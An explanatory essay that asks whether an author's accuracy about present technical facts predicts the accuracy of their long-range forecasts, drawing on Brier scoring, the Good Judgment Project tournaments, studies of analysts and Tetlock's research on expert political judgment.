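# Does accuracy about present technical detail predict accuracy in long-range forecasts?

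## The question and how forecasts are scored

A long-range forecast resolves, meaning its outcome becomes known, ten or more years after it is made. Governments, investors and charities act on such forecasts long before then, so someone has to judge them before they resolve. Suppose an engineer who works with batteries reads a confident thirty-year forecast that most houses in the country will run on their own solar panels and batteries by 2056. The engineer notices that the author names the wrong company as the world's largest maker of battery cells and puts the yearly fall in battery prices at nearly twice the true figure. Should these mistakes make the engineer trust the forecast less?

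The forecast can't be scored until 2056, and the forecaster's record is unlikely to help. In *Futurist predictions* (2022), a long review of well-known futurists, Dan Luu observes that only a tiny fraction of the people now making predictions ten to fifty years out have a track record, so a reader has to look at something else. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which looked for evidence on long-range forecasting, pointed out that a well-designed new study would need at least ten years to produce results, and old forecasts are often too vague to score instead.

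People therefore use substitutes, some of them formal. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), a running test of AI forecasting systems, scores forecasts on open prediction-market questions by comparing them with the market crowd's forecast from the day before. Its rationale is that crowd forecasts tend towards the truth as the resolution date approaches. That seems fair for a question that closes next month, but much less so for one that closes in thirty years. In reciprocal scoring, described in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), organisers pay forecasters for predicting what a separate group of skilled forecasters will answer. Both methods measure agreement with other forecasters, so neither can detect a mistake that everyone shares.

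Checking the author's facts avoids that trouble, since the answers exist today. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between rival experts without sharing their knowledge. He compares the novice to a juror who did not see the crime and cannot check a witness's story directly, but can find out whether the witness was there and has good eyesight. Fact-checking a forecast is a similar indirect test of the author's reliability. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, in *What comes after epistemic spot checks* (Aceso Under Glass, 2019), describes checking a sample of claims from a non-fiction book, on the assumption that the sample represents the whole.

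Checking is also fallible. Van Nostrand looked up the claim that nobody built ships larger than Roman ones until the 15th century, and a web search seemed to confirm it. She caught the error only because she knew enough about medieval China to look up Chinese ships, which passed the Roman size about a century before European ships did. Readers of a forecast likewise find only the mistakes they already know enough to notice.

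### Three meanings of "getting the details right"

The engineer's complaint is that the author got the details wrong. That phrase covers three different abilities, and people move between them without noticing.

Accuracy about present technical detail means correctly stating checkable facts about how things stand or work now, such as a price, a growth rate or how a device operates. Anyone with patience and a good library can get most of these facts right.

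Knowing the technical details of the present is different from making accurate short-range forecasts, which resolve within about three years. A person could know the price of every battery on sale today and still have no idea of next year's prices. Goldman's definition of an expert makes the same distinction, requiring both a substantial body of truths about a field and the ability to use them to reach true answers to new questions.

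Another ability is understanding the mechanism that produces change. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) separates durable principles of cause and effect from knowledge of a particular case. For the spread of nuclear weapons, the principles include how centrifuges enrich uranium, while a satellite photograph of a North Korean reactor gives knowledge of a particular case. The photograph may be out of date within months, but the physics of centrifuges will be the same in thirty years, so understanding the mechanism looks like the ability a long-range forecaster most needs.

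It is also the hardest of the three to check from outside, and correct facts do not guarantee it. Van Nostrand checked two books on the collapse of the western Roman empire for Aceso Under Glass, Kyle Harper's *The Fate of Rome* and Bryan Ward-Perkins's *The Fall of Rome*. Both passed almost flawlessly. Yet Harper and Ward-Perkins attribute the collapse to very different causes, and each gives the other's explanation almost no space. The word "plague" occurs 651 times in Harper's book and 6 times in Ward-Perkins's. Checking only the facts would give a reader no grounds for preferring either account.

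### The chain of inference

A reader who concludes that an author is probably right about 2056 because the author knows the facts is making several assumptions, any one of which could be false even if the others are true.

Knowing more present facts may not improve short-range forecasts if near-term events depend mostly on chance, or if knowledgeable people become overconfident. A forecaster who did well last year also may not do well next year, because in a large enough crowd somebody will have an excellent year by luck.

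A further assumption is that skill at short horizons predicts skill at long ones, where the horizon is the time between making a forecast and its resolution. Tetlock and colleagues hypothesize a version of this, that accuracy should decline more slowly with distance for experts who show a firmer command of useful knowledge in the early periods. The assumption could be wrong, because close attention to this month's news may help answer a question about next spring but be useless for one about 2056.

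The engineer reasons in the opposite direction, thinking less of a forecast after finding a mistake in it. This is sound only if bad forecasts contain such mistakes more often than good ones do, and how far the engineer should lower their opinion depends on how much more often.

### Scoring a probability

Testing any of these assumptions requires a measure of accuracy, and most of the studies use the Brier score. For each question, it takes the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. These values are then averaged over questions, and a lower score is better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% probability scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not.

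Confident misses therefore worsen a score sharply. A forecaster who says 90% on ten questions averages 0.09 if right on nine of them, but 0.25 if right on only seven, which is the same score as answering 50% to every question.

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), the meteorologist Glenn Brier wanted a score that would give weather forecasters no reason to state anything but their real opinion. Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome has this effect. Someone who believes that rain is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, and a worse score of 0.30 by claiming that rain is certain.

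Brier's original version adds the squared gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives scores twice as large as those here. The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting project led by Philip Tetlock and others, also used that version. In *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), a 75% forecast of an event that happens scores 0.125, compared with 0.0625 on the 0-to-1 scale. Anyone comparing scores between studies has to check which scale the researchers used.

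Calibration and resolution both improve a Brier score. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will happen. Resolution is how well a forecaster separates events that happen from events that do not, beyond what quoting the base rate would achieve. The base rate is how often events of that kind happen in comparable cases.

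Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, illustrate the difference between calibration and resolution with an imaginary conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% has perfect calibration and no resolution. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the future pope, and about 0.5% to each of the other 95. Their calibration is worse, because one in five of the 10% group becomes pope and nobody in the 0.5% group does. But their forecast is still plainly more useful, and its Brier score is slightly better, at about 0.0085 against 0.0099.

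The arithmetic behind this is a simple identity:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the share of those events that happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between each of those shares and the overall share. Uncertainty depends only on the questions; it is highest when half the events happen and zero when all or none do. The statistician Stephan Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition* (2025), works through a made-up set of 64 forecasts, of which 30 concern events that happened:

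| Stated probability | Number of forecasts | Events that happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 25% | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| 50% | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| 75% | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| 100% | 8 | 7 | 88% |

The Brier score is 0.199. The uncertainty term contributes 0.249, so the difficulty of the questions affects the score far more than the forecaster's performance does. Calibration error adds only 0.012, mostly because a quarter of the events forecast as impossible happened. Resolution subtracts 0.061.

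Judging forecasters this way requires many forecasts. If houses in 2056 draw their power from the grid, an author who gave 90% to the solar forecast will score 0.81 on it, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster will also get that score on one in ten forecasts made at 90%. The engineer could learn little from a single outcome, even if it were available today.

### Base rates, baselines and correlations

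Because Brier scores depend so much on the questions, a score means little without a baseline. A forecaster who knows only the correct base rate, b, and always states it can expect a score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for events that happen half the time and 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time. For this reason, Open Philanthropy warns against comparing people who forecast different things. Someone who forecasts sports or the weather may score better than someone who forecasts rare disasters simply because they picked easier questions.

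The remedy is a baseline, a simple rule such as "no change" or "the trend continues" that a forecaster should beat to show skill. The World Meteorological Organization's guide to checking forecasts, on the site of the *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, defines skill as accuracy relative to a reference forecast. Brier's example has ten forecasts of rain, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another would do best by saying 30% every time, and would score 0.21 on the 0-to-1 scale. The actual forecasts did better, scoring about 0.095, a little under half of that. Over thirty years "the trend continues" can be hard to beat, and a forecaster who only matches it has not shown skill.

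Studies of whether one quality goes with another, such as factual knowledge with forecasting accuracy, usually report a correlation. This is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line when plotted against each other. At 1 the points lie exactly on a rising line, at −1 they lie exactly on a falling line, and at 0 there is no straight-line relation. Lower Brier scores are better, so a negative correlation between knowledge and Brier score means that more knowledgeable people tend to forecast more accurately.

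The square of a correlation is the share of the variance it accounts for, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If quiz scores correlate at 0.4 with forecasting accuracy, they account for 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, or 16%, of the variance in accuracy. Someone who uses the quiz scores to guess each person's accuracy will then make squared errors 16% smaller, on average, than someone who guesses the group's mean for everyone. If both measures follow a bell curve and two people are picked at random, the one with the higher quiz score will be the better forecaster about 63% of the time. A correlation of this size is useful for choosing a team of fifty, but it is weak grounds for trusting one author.

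Correlations also weaken with each step in a chain of inference. In a hypothetical case, if knowledge correlated at 0.4 with short-range accuracy, short-range accuracy correlated at 0.4 with long-range accuracy, and knowledge helped in no other way, then knowledge would correlate with long-range accuracy at only 0.16, accounting for less than 3% of the variance. Each assumption in the chain therefore needs its own test.

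### Surface errors and premise errors

None of these measures distinguishes between the engineer's two mistakes. Naming the wrong company as the largest maker of battery cells is a surface error, a mistake about present detail that the forecast's argument does not depend on. Correcting the name would make the case for solar houses in 2056 no stronger or weaker. The mistake about prices is a premise error, one that the argument does depend on, because cheap batteries are the engineer's reason for expecting those houses.

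A real example of a premise error is the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil's 2001 claim that medicine and technology were adding "almost a half a year every year" to human longevity. He predicted that within ten years the gain would exceed a year every year, so that a person's remaining life expectancy would stop shrinking. Luu compared the starting figure with data showing that life expectancy was growing by 0.2 years a year in the United States and by 0.3 worldwide, with much of the worldwide gain coming from poorer countries catching up. The rate of gain had to roughly double in a decade from Kurzweil's figure, but grow fivefold from the American one.

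We can tell the two kinds of mistake apart by correcting the mistake and checking whether the argument's conclusion changes. Which kind it is depends on the forecast as well as the fact. For example, a wrong company name could well be a premise error in a forecast about which firms will dominate the battery trade.

A conclusion may be true even if the author's premise for it is wrong. In the 1998 book *Futurewise*, Patrick Dixon expected people who were serious about protecting their data to back it up online. He reasoned that hard disks already held two gigabytes or more while floppy disks held less than two megabytes, so a backup would take thousands of floppies. Luu points out that 100-megabyte Zip disks were common at the time, and about twenty of them would have held two gigabytes. Tape was also available. Online backup won because it was more convenient, so Dixon predicted the outcome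 correctly but for the wrong reason.

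## Whether factual knowledge and past results predict short-range accuracy

The engineer who checks a forecaster's facts about batteries assumes that people who know such facts make better forecasts. This assumption is easiest to test on short-range questions, because researchers can score thousands of forecasts within a year or two and compare the scores with what each forecaster knew at the start. They can also use the scores to check whether forecasters who do well one year tend to do well the next.

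### The Good Judgment Project

Much of the evidence comes from a tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence services. Five university-based teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for events around the world. The Good Judgment Project won. It recruited thousands of volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth, and combined their forecasts. Each year it named the most accurate 2% of its forecasters superforecasters and put them together in teams for the following year.

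IARPA chose the questions, so the researchers could not tailor them to their own theories. One asked whether the ratings agency Moody's would downgrade Greek government debt between 3 October and 30 November 2011. Another asked whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between 9 January and 1 April 2012. According to Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reasonable answers were supposed to lie between 10% and 90%. Most questions concerned events between a month and a year away, and they stayed open for 109 days on average. Forecasters could change their answers as often as they liked until a question closed.

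In *The psychology of intelligence analysis*, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues analysed the first two years, using data from the 743 people who took part in both and made at least 30 predictions. All of them had a university degree, nearly two thirds had some postgraduate training, and 83% were men. Participants spent about two hours on psychological and political tests before entering and attempted an average of 121 of the 199 questions. The researchers left the superforecasters out of the main analysis because their working conditions were so different, but including them did not change the results.

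These forecasters did far better than chance. Their average Brier score was 0.15 on the 0-to-1 scale, against about 0.27 for someone who spreads the probability evenly over the possible answers. They favoured the right answer on 75% of days, compared with 47% expected from guessing. Their accuracy also varied a good deal from person to person, so there were differences that the tests might predict.

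### What a knowledge test predicts

The project's political knowledge tests closely resemble the engineer's fact-checking. Forecasters marked statements about current affairs as true or false, including that Azerbaijan and Armenia had formally settled their border dispute and that India now allowed full foreign ownership of business ventures. The average score was 82% on 35 statements in the first year and 76% on 50 in the second.

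Mellers and colleagues then correlated each measure with forecasting accuracy. Because people chose which questions to answer, they first standardised the Brier scores within each question so that nobody gained by picking easy ones. As before, a negative correlation means that higher values on a measure went with better accuracy.

| Measure | Correlation with Brier score | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
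| Frequency of updating | −0.49 | 24% |
| Working in a team | −0.30 | 9% |
| Time spent deliberating | −0.30 | 9% |
| Intelligence tests, combined | −0.22 | 5% |
| Political knowledge tests, combined | −0.22 | 5% |
| Training in probability | −0.17 | 3% |
| Actively open-minded thinking | −0.10 | 1% |

Each team had about 15 members, who shared news and argued over the evidence on a website. The training taught people to look for comparable past cases, average several estimates and watch for common biases. Actively open-minded thinking, measured by questionnaire, is the willingness to consider evidence against one's own beliefs.

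Factual knowledge therefore does predict short-range accuracy, about as well as intelligence does and rather better than open-mindedness. But the link is weak. On the same bell-curve assumption as before, the better informed of two randomly picked forecasters will be the more accurate about 57% of the time. (Readers who look up the paper will find a correlation of 0.59 between knowledge and accuracy in its text. The paper's own table of correlations shows that 0.59 is the correlation between the two knowledge tests.)

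Knowledge also predicted accuracy independently of intelligence. Scores on the knowledge tests hardly correlated with scores on the intelligence tests, and the knowledge scores still predicted accuracy after the researchers controlled for intelligence, open-mindedness, training and teamwork.

Later studies found even weaker correlations. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, used data from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, IARPA's follow-up tournament. Volunteers took a 50-item true-or-false quiz in 2018, and workers paid through Amazon's Mechanical Turk took a 15-item version in 2019. In both years, the share of correct answers correlated at only about 0.1 with forecasting accuracy. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, also found a correlation of 0.1 among 515 people who had forecast alone over four seasons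 of the Good Judgment Project.

### Why the link is weak

The correlations are low partly because the quizzes measured knowledge poorly. Psychologists gauge a test's reliability by how strongly its items correlate with one another, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The Good Judgment Project's two knowledge tests had reliabilities of only 0.53 and 0.64. A standard correction for this noise divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. The accuracy scores had a reliability of 0.88, so the second test's correlation of 0.20 becomes 0.20 / √(0.64 × 0.88), or about 0.27. That is still only 7% of the variance. The quizzes in the follow-up tournament were worse, with reliabilities of 0.44 and zero. A quiz with zero reliability can't rank people by knowledge, so the 2019 result is very weak evidence about whether knowledge helps.

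The participants were also too alike. They were educated volunteers answering questions about foreign politics, and most of them already knew most of the answers. Atanasov and Himmelstein illustrate the general problem with an imaginary tournament that admits only people with IQs above 140, where IQ would probably seem to matter little. Comparing well-informed people with slightly better-informed ones does not show how a badly informed person would do. Mellers and colleagues describe a question about whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by the end of September 2011. Someone who had read only that most members were in favour might have expected recognition at once, while someone who knew how the UN works would have known that the permanent members of the Security Council had many ways to delay a vote.

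Some knowledge, then, is probably necessary, and more of it probably brings diminishing returns. If so, an author who gets basic facts wrong is likely to forecast worse than these correlations suggest, but getting every fact right instead of most of them hardly improves an author's expected accuracy. The tournaments can't confirm this because they had so few badly informed participants.

These results also don't show that learning more facts makes anyone a better forecaster. The researchers could conclude that training and teamwork improve accuracy because they assigned people to training and teams at random, but they didn't randomly assign knowledge. More knowledgeable forecasters also updated more often, which accounts for part of their advantage. Mellers and colleagues point out that causation could run the other way, since people who become absorbed in a tournament may learn more about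 politics as a result.

Frequency of updating has the highest correlation in the table, but it is of little use to someone judging a long-range forecast, who has a single forecast and no later revisions to go by. People who revise an answer every week can use news that did not exist when the question opened. When Mellers and colleagues scored only each person's first forecast on a question, the effect of updating vanished, while the associations with knowledge, intelligence and the other measures remained strong.

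How well people judged their own knowledge predicted accuracy slightly better than the knowledge itself. In the follow-up tournament, participants said how confident they were in each quiz answer, and the researchers measured overconfidence by subtracting the share they got right from their average confidence. Overconfidence had a correlation of between −0.13 and −0.15 with accuracy, compared with 0.1 for knowledge. The difference in strength is too small to support a firm conclusion, but it suggests that an author who states a wrong fact with complete confidence deserves a little more suspicion than one who marks it as a guess.

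### Which kinds of knowledge help

The Forecasting Research Institute has developed a one-hour test for finding good forecasters without a months-long tournament. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that the test explains 75% of the variance in people's accuracy in forecasting a wide variety of events. This equals a correlation of about 0.87, compared with 0.22 for political knowledge in the Good Judgment Project.

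Bayesian reasoning and sensitivity to base rates were among the abilities that predicted accuracy, even after allowing for general intelligence. Bayesian reasoning means revising a probability by the right amount when new evidence arrives. When asked whether a particular government will fall within three months, a forecaster who is sensitive to base rates starts with how often similar governments fall in any three months. If a minister then resigns, a forecaster who is good at Bayesian reasoning considers how much more common resignations are before a government falls than at other times.

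The test also includes real forecasting questions, which probably account for some of the 75%, since a sample of someone's forecasting ought to predict the rest of it. The top fifth of test-takers forecast about as accurately as superforecasters, but a third of the superforecasters who took the test did not score above the 75th percentile.

Other evidence also favours base rates. The Good Judgment Project asked trained forecasters which of the principles they had learned they had used for each forecast. Kokotajlo notes that only one, the use of comparison classes (sets of similar past cases from which base rates come), had a significant positive correlation with success. Atanasov and Himmelstein review two analyses of the written explanations that people gave for their forecasts. People who often mentioned comparison classes were more accurate, with correlations of 0.18 and 0.32. Accuracy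 also tended to be higher among people who wrote more about the past and lower among those who wrote more about the future.

These results suggest that some facts help a forecaster much more than others. They don't show that facts are unimportant, since a base rate is also a checkable fact. Knowing how often border disputes end within a year helps answer more questions than knowing that one dispute remains unsettled. The quizzes did not separate these two kinds of fact, so this is an inference. By the same reasoning, the engineer should worry more about the wrong rate of decline in battery prices than about the wrong company name, even before asking which of them the forecast depends on.

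### Past accuracy as a guide to later accuracy

A forecaster's past results predict accuracy better than a knowledge quiz does. In the Good Judgment Project, Mellers and colleagues identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after 25 questions had closed, when people had attempted about 15 of them on average. They then tracked both groups over the remaining 174 questions. The early leaders stayed ahead by an average of 0.54 standard deviations for the rest of the two years. The gap would have closed if success had been mostly luck.

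People who did well on yes-or-no questions also tended to do well on questions with several possible answers, and those who did well on questions about one region of the world tended to do well on questions about others.

The strength of the link depends on how researchers measure it, as these correlations between one set of a person's results and another show:

| Comparison | Correlation | Source |
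|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project, random halves of each person's questions | 0.75 | Atanasov and Himmelstein |
| Good Judgment Project, one year and the next | 0.65 | Kokotajlo |
| Good Judgment Project, leaderboard rank in successive seasons | 0.37 and 0.44 | Atanasov and Himmelstein |
| Good Judgment Project, rank by prediction-market earnings in successive seasons | 0.25 and 0.18 | Atanasov and Himmelstein |
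| Follow-up tournament, earlier and later questions, volunteers | 0.36 to 0.40 | *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* |
| Follow-up tournament, earlier and later questions, paid workers | 0.54 to 0.66 | *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* |

Random halves give the highest figure partly because both halves come from the same months. Someone who had plenty of time to follow the news that year, or who understood the current crisis well, does better on both. To judge whether to trust a forecaster's next prediction, a reader needs the comparisons across time, which are mostly lower. The figures for volunteers and paid workers probably differ because the volunteers had forecast on about 14 questions each and the paid workers on about 55, so luck had more influence on the volunteers' scores.

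Even the lower figures for people who stated probabilities are well above the 0.1 to 0.2 for knowledge quizzes. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023) accept in *The Wisdom of Many in Few* that forecasters need domain knowledge and reasoning ability, but they call past accuracy the best predictor of future accuracy.

Superforecasters look even more consistent. About 70% of them kept their status from one year to the next, according to Kokotajlo, who takes this as proof that their success was not mostly luck. That conclusion seems right, but 70% probably overstates how stable individual skill is. If scores followed bell curves and correlated at 0.65 between years, only about 27% of one year's top 2% would finish in the top 2% again. The most likely reason for the difference is that the project put superforecasters in elite teams for the next year, since teamwork improved the accuracy of ordinary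 forecasters too.

### How long a record has to be

A former participant in the Good Judgment Project estimates, in a newsletter article also called *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, that it takes around 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from people who made some lucky guesses. The project needed nine months to collect that many.

A shorter record can still be informative. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* measured how much more useful a record became as more questions resolved. With no record to use, intelligence, thinking style, quiz results, age, sex and education together explained 14% of the variance in the volunteers' accuracy, and the quiz score itself contributed under 1%. Once 20 questions had resolved, information about past performance predicted accuracy better than those traits and scores did, but the most useful part of it was the number of forecasts a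 person had made, which is mainly a sign of effort. Past accuracy became the best single predictor only after about 40 questions. After 80, a model that included past performance explained 34% to 57% of the variance in accuracy on later questions, depending on how the researchers calculated skill. The highest figure came from a method that allows for when each forecast was made and gives more weight to questions that separate good forecasters from bad ones.

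Scoring forecasters by their agreement with the crowd avoids the wait for questions to resolve. In work that Atanasov and Himmelstein review, when two forecasters were compared on 30 questions, the one whose forecasts were closer to the crowd's was more accurate on other questions about 65% of the time. They suggest using such measures when questions will not resolve for years, though the evidence for the measures comes from questions that resolved quickly.

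Very few long-range forecasters have 40 scored predictions, let alone 100. The two or three successes usually listed on a book jacket are far too few to judge a forecaster's accuracy.

### Regression to the mean

When a forecaster is chosen for having the best record, even a long record overstates how well they will do next. Scores combine skill and luck. The people at the top of a ranking are better than average, but most of them have also been luckier, and the luck doesn't carry over. Their next scores therefore tend to fall back towards the average, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

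If the average and the spread of scores stay the same from year to year, the best guess for someone's next score is

expected next score = average + correlation × (last score − average)

Suppose the average Brier score in a large group is 0.15, and one year's scores correlate at 0.4 with the next year's, roughly as in the volunteer tournament. A forecaster who scored an excellent 0.09 last year was 0.06 better than average. The best guess for this year is 0.15 − 0.4 × 0.06 = 0.126, which keeps 40% of that lead. Someone who scored a poor 0.21 should improve to 0.174, even if neither forecaster has changed. With a correlation of 0.65, the best guess for the excellent forecaster would be 0.111, and with a correlation of zero, it would be 0.15.

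Coin tossing is a more extreme example. If 1,000 people each guess ten coin tosses, about one will probably get all ten right. That person should expect to get five of the next ten right.

### Two tests from business

Stock analysts offer a good test of whether results from forecasting tournaments, which are artificial, hold among people who forecast for a living. Analysts forecast companies' earnings, which anyone can check once the companies report them. They also recommend buying or selling the same companies' shares, which requires a harder judgment about whether the market has the price wrong. In *Do Accurate Earnings Forecasts Facilitate Superior Investment Recommendations?* (2006), Roger Loh and Mujtaba Mian sorted analysts into five groups by the accuracy of their earnings forecasts. After adjusting for the kinds of risk that usually explain share returns, the recommendations of the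 most accurate fifth earned 1.27 percentage points a month more than those of the least accurate fifth.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to judge a difficult forecast by checking something easier, but forecasting earnings and recommending shares were unusually close tasks. Expected earnings are one of the main reasons to buy a share, so the recommendation depends partly on the earnings forecast. Both judgments also concern the near future of the same company. The result gives no reason to expect that accuracy on an unrelated fact would have predicted good recommendations equally well.

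Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that correctly predicting a rare, extreme outcome can be a sign of poor judgment. They derived this from a mathematical model and found the same pattern in laboratory experiments and in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters. In the survey, forecasters who correctly predicted extreme outcomes tended to be less accurate overall.

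Suppose, for example, that a financial crash occurs in one year out of twenty. A cautious forecaster gives a crash a 5% chance every year, and an alarmist gives it 90%. In the year of the crash, the alarmist gets a Brier score of 0.01 and the cautious forecaster 0.90 (lower is better), so the alarmist becomes famous. Over all twenty years, the cautious forecaster averages about 0.05 and the alarmist 0.77. Forecasters who respect base rates rarely predict extreme events with confidence, so many of the correct predictions come from people who predict such events all the time.

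Tournament records avoid this problem because they count every forecast, including the failures. Reputations are usually not based on a full record, and a long-range forecaster's often rests on a single striking success. Judging an author who foresaw a famous crash or invention requires knowing what else the author predicted at the time. If nobody kept a list of those predictions, the success is weak evidence of skill and could even count against the author.

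### The limits of short questions

These results all come from short horizons. Mellers and colleagues found that, with few exceptions, the same measures predicted accuracy on their short, medium and long questions, but their longest question was open for 418 days. In the follow-up tournament, questions lasted an average of 68 days in the first season and 87 in the second. Kokotajlo argues that the habits of good forecasters look like general truth-finding skills and should be useful elsewhere, but he acknowledges that the project did not directly test forecasts of events decades away.

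The closest evidence linking short-range to long-range accuracy comes from Tetlock's study of political experts, published in 2005. Experts who were well calibrated on short-term questions also tended to be well calibrated on longer-term ones. Atanasov and Himmelstein give the correlation as 0.53, about as high as the correlations between successive seasons of a tournament. But according to Mellers and colleagues, the study's questions reached only up to five years ahead, half the minimum for a long-range forecast. Superforecasters have since given probabilities for threats to humanity as far off as 2100, but nobody can score those forecasts yet.

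## Specialists and generalists compared

The Good Judgment Project mostly compared well-informed volunteers with slightly better-informed ones, which is a weak test of whether knowledge improves forecasts. A stronger test is to compare people who have spent their careers on a subject with people who have not. If knowing the detail helps, specialists should be clearly more accurate, especially on questions in their own field.

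### Two decades of expert forecasts

Philip Tetlock ran the most thorough test of this kind before he led the Good Judgment Project, and published it in 2005 as the book *Expert Political Judgment*. According to Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, he recruited 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living, and had 82,361 forecasts from them by 2003. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, put the number at some 28,000. Both figures are probably right, because a typical question required a probability for each of three possible outcomes, and 82,361 probabilities would make about 27,500 predictions.

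The participants included economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. They typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience, according to *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review on Jason Collins's blog. Each person forecast events in four countries, two inside their field and two outside it. Experts might be asked whether a government would lose ground, hold its position or strengthen it at the next election, or whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. They divided ten points among the three outcomes.

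According to Open Philanthropy, most of the questions Tetlock called long-term were about events three to five years away, and the short-term ones were about events a year or two away. Only a few ten-year forecasts had reached their target dates when the book came out.

He compared the experts with several mechanical rivals. The most famous is the "chimp", which gives every outcome the same probability. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a summary of the book on the blog Overcoming Bias, lists how they scored on a measure of accuracy where higher is better:

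| Forecaster or rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Statistical models using past values of several quantities | 0.07 |
| Continuing the trend in each case, cautiously | 0.035 |
| Continuing the trend in each case, aggressively | 0.025 |
| Human experts | 0.00 |
| Base rates for the whole period, including the years being forecast | 0.00 |
| Chimp | −0.01 |
| Base rates from the recent past, two versions | −0.025 and −0.045 |

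The experts barely beat random guessing and did worse than rules that extended the recent trend. The statistical models explained 47% of the variance in outcomes on average, while even the best human forecasters struggled to explain more than 20%. But the two simple rules based on how common outcomes had been in the recent past did worse than random guessing, probably because a base rate helps only if the years it comes from resemble the years ahead.

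Specialist knowledge made almost no difference overall. Experts forecasting inside their field did about as well as those forecasting outside it. Neither years of experience nor access to classified information predicted better scores, and fame predicted slightly worse ones.

Gavin Leech, who reviewed the evidence on this question with Misha Yagudin, checked Tetlock's book and found that the people Tetlock called "dilettantes" were PhD-level experts forecasting outside their precise area. Tetlock doesn't define the word until the last appendix, and it has confused many readers, who remember the book as showing that clever amateurs match experts. His main comparison shows that a specialist in Soviet politics had little advantage over, say, a specialist in Canadian politics when both answered questions about the Soviet Union. It doesn't show how either would compare with someone who had no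 training in politics.

A group of Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than the experts. The students had less experience of every kind as well as less knowledge, so knowledge alone may not explain the gap. Still, the gap fits the quiz results from the Good Judgment Project, where some knowledge looked necessary and more brought diminishing returns. Gardner and Tetlock place the point of diminishing returns at about the level of an attentive reader of a serious news magazine such as *The Economist*. They put the added predictive value of a PhD or a professorship at close to zero.

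### The dart-throwing chimpanzee

Tetlock rejects the popular account of these results, in which experts do no better than chance, or even worse. The journalist Jonah Lehrer, for example, introduced an interview with Tetlock by writing that the pundits picked the right answer less than 33% of the time, so a chimp throwing darts would have beaten most of them. In their 2023 paper, Tetlock and colleagues write that the study did not show that the experts forecast no better than a chimp, and that reviewers eager to expose false expertise often exaggerated how badly the experts did.

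A probability score depends on a forecaster's confidence as well as on how often the forecaster is right, though it is easy to mistake for a count of right answers. Suppose a pundit faces a series of questions with three equally common outcomes and picks the right one half the time, compared with the third expected from guessing. If the pundit gives each favourite 80% and the other two outcomes 10% each, the average Brier score is 0.38 on the 0-to-1 scale, where lower is better. Giving all three outcomes an equal chance every time would score 0.33, which beats the pundit. With the same knowledge but less confidence, giving each favourite 50% and the others 25% each, the pundit would score 0.31 and win.

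An expert whose forecasts are less accurate than random guessing may still know a good deal about the subject. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that overconfidence was the major finding of *Expert Political Judgment*. According to Steve LeCompte's review of the book, this overconfidence led forecasters to give too much probability to change and too little to the status quo, and specialists did this more than dilettantes.

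The economist Bryan Caplan objected on different grounds in a post for Econlib (2005). He complained that Tetlock had deliberately left out questions that experts would find dumb, which are the ones on which a field has reached a consensus. Caplan concluded that experts are overconfident about controversial matters, but that this is not evidence against their core findings. He later wrote, also for Econlib (2007), that the questions were too hard for experts and too easy for chimps, the stand-in for random guessing. The short list of answers also helped the chimps because, as Collins points out in a blog post, it prevented anyone from wasting probability on absurd outcomes such as growth of a million per cent.

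Caplan's objection is a good one against the comparison with the chimp, because a fuller range of questions would have included many that an informed person gets right and a chimp doesn't. It explains less well why experts lost to trend extrapolation, which would also have got many of the easy questions right. People also seldom consult a forecaster about matters on which everyone in the field already agrees.

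### Foxes and hedgehogs

The averages obscure a large difference between two kinds of expert. Tetlock called them foxes and hedgehogs, following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who took the names from a line by the Greek poet Archilochus: the fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs explain most events with a single favourite theory, prize simplicity and often call outcomes certain or impossible. Foxes take ideas from many sources, tolerate contradictions and hedge their predictions. Gardner and Tetlock report that hedgehogs were more likely to say "moreover" and foxes to say "however".

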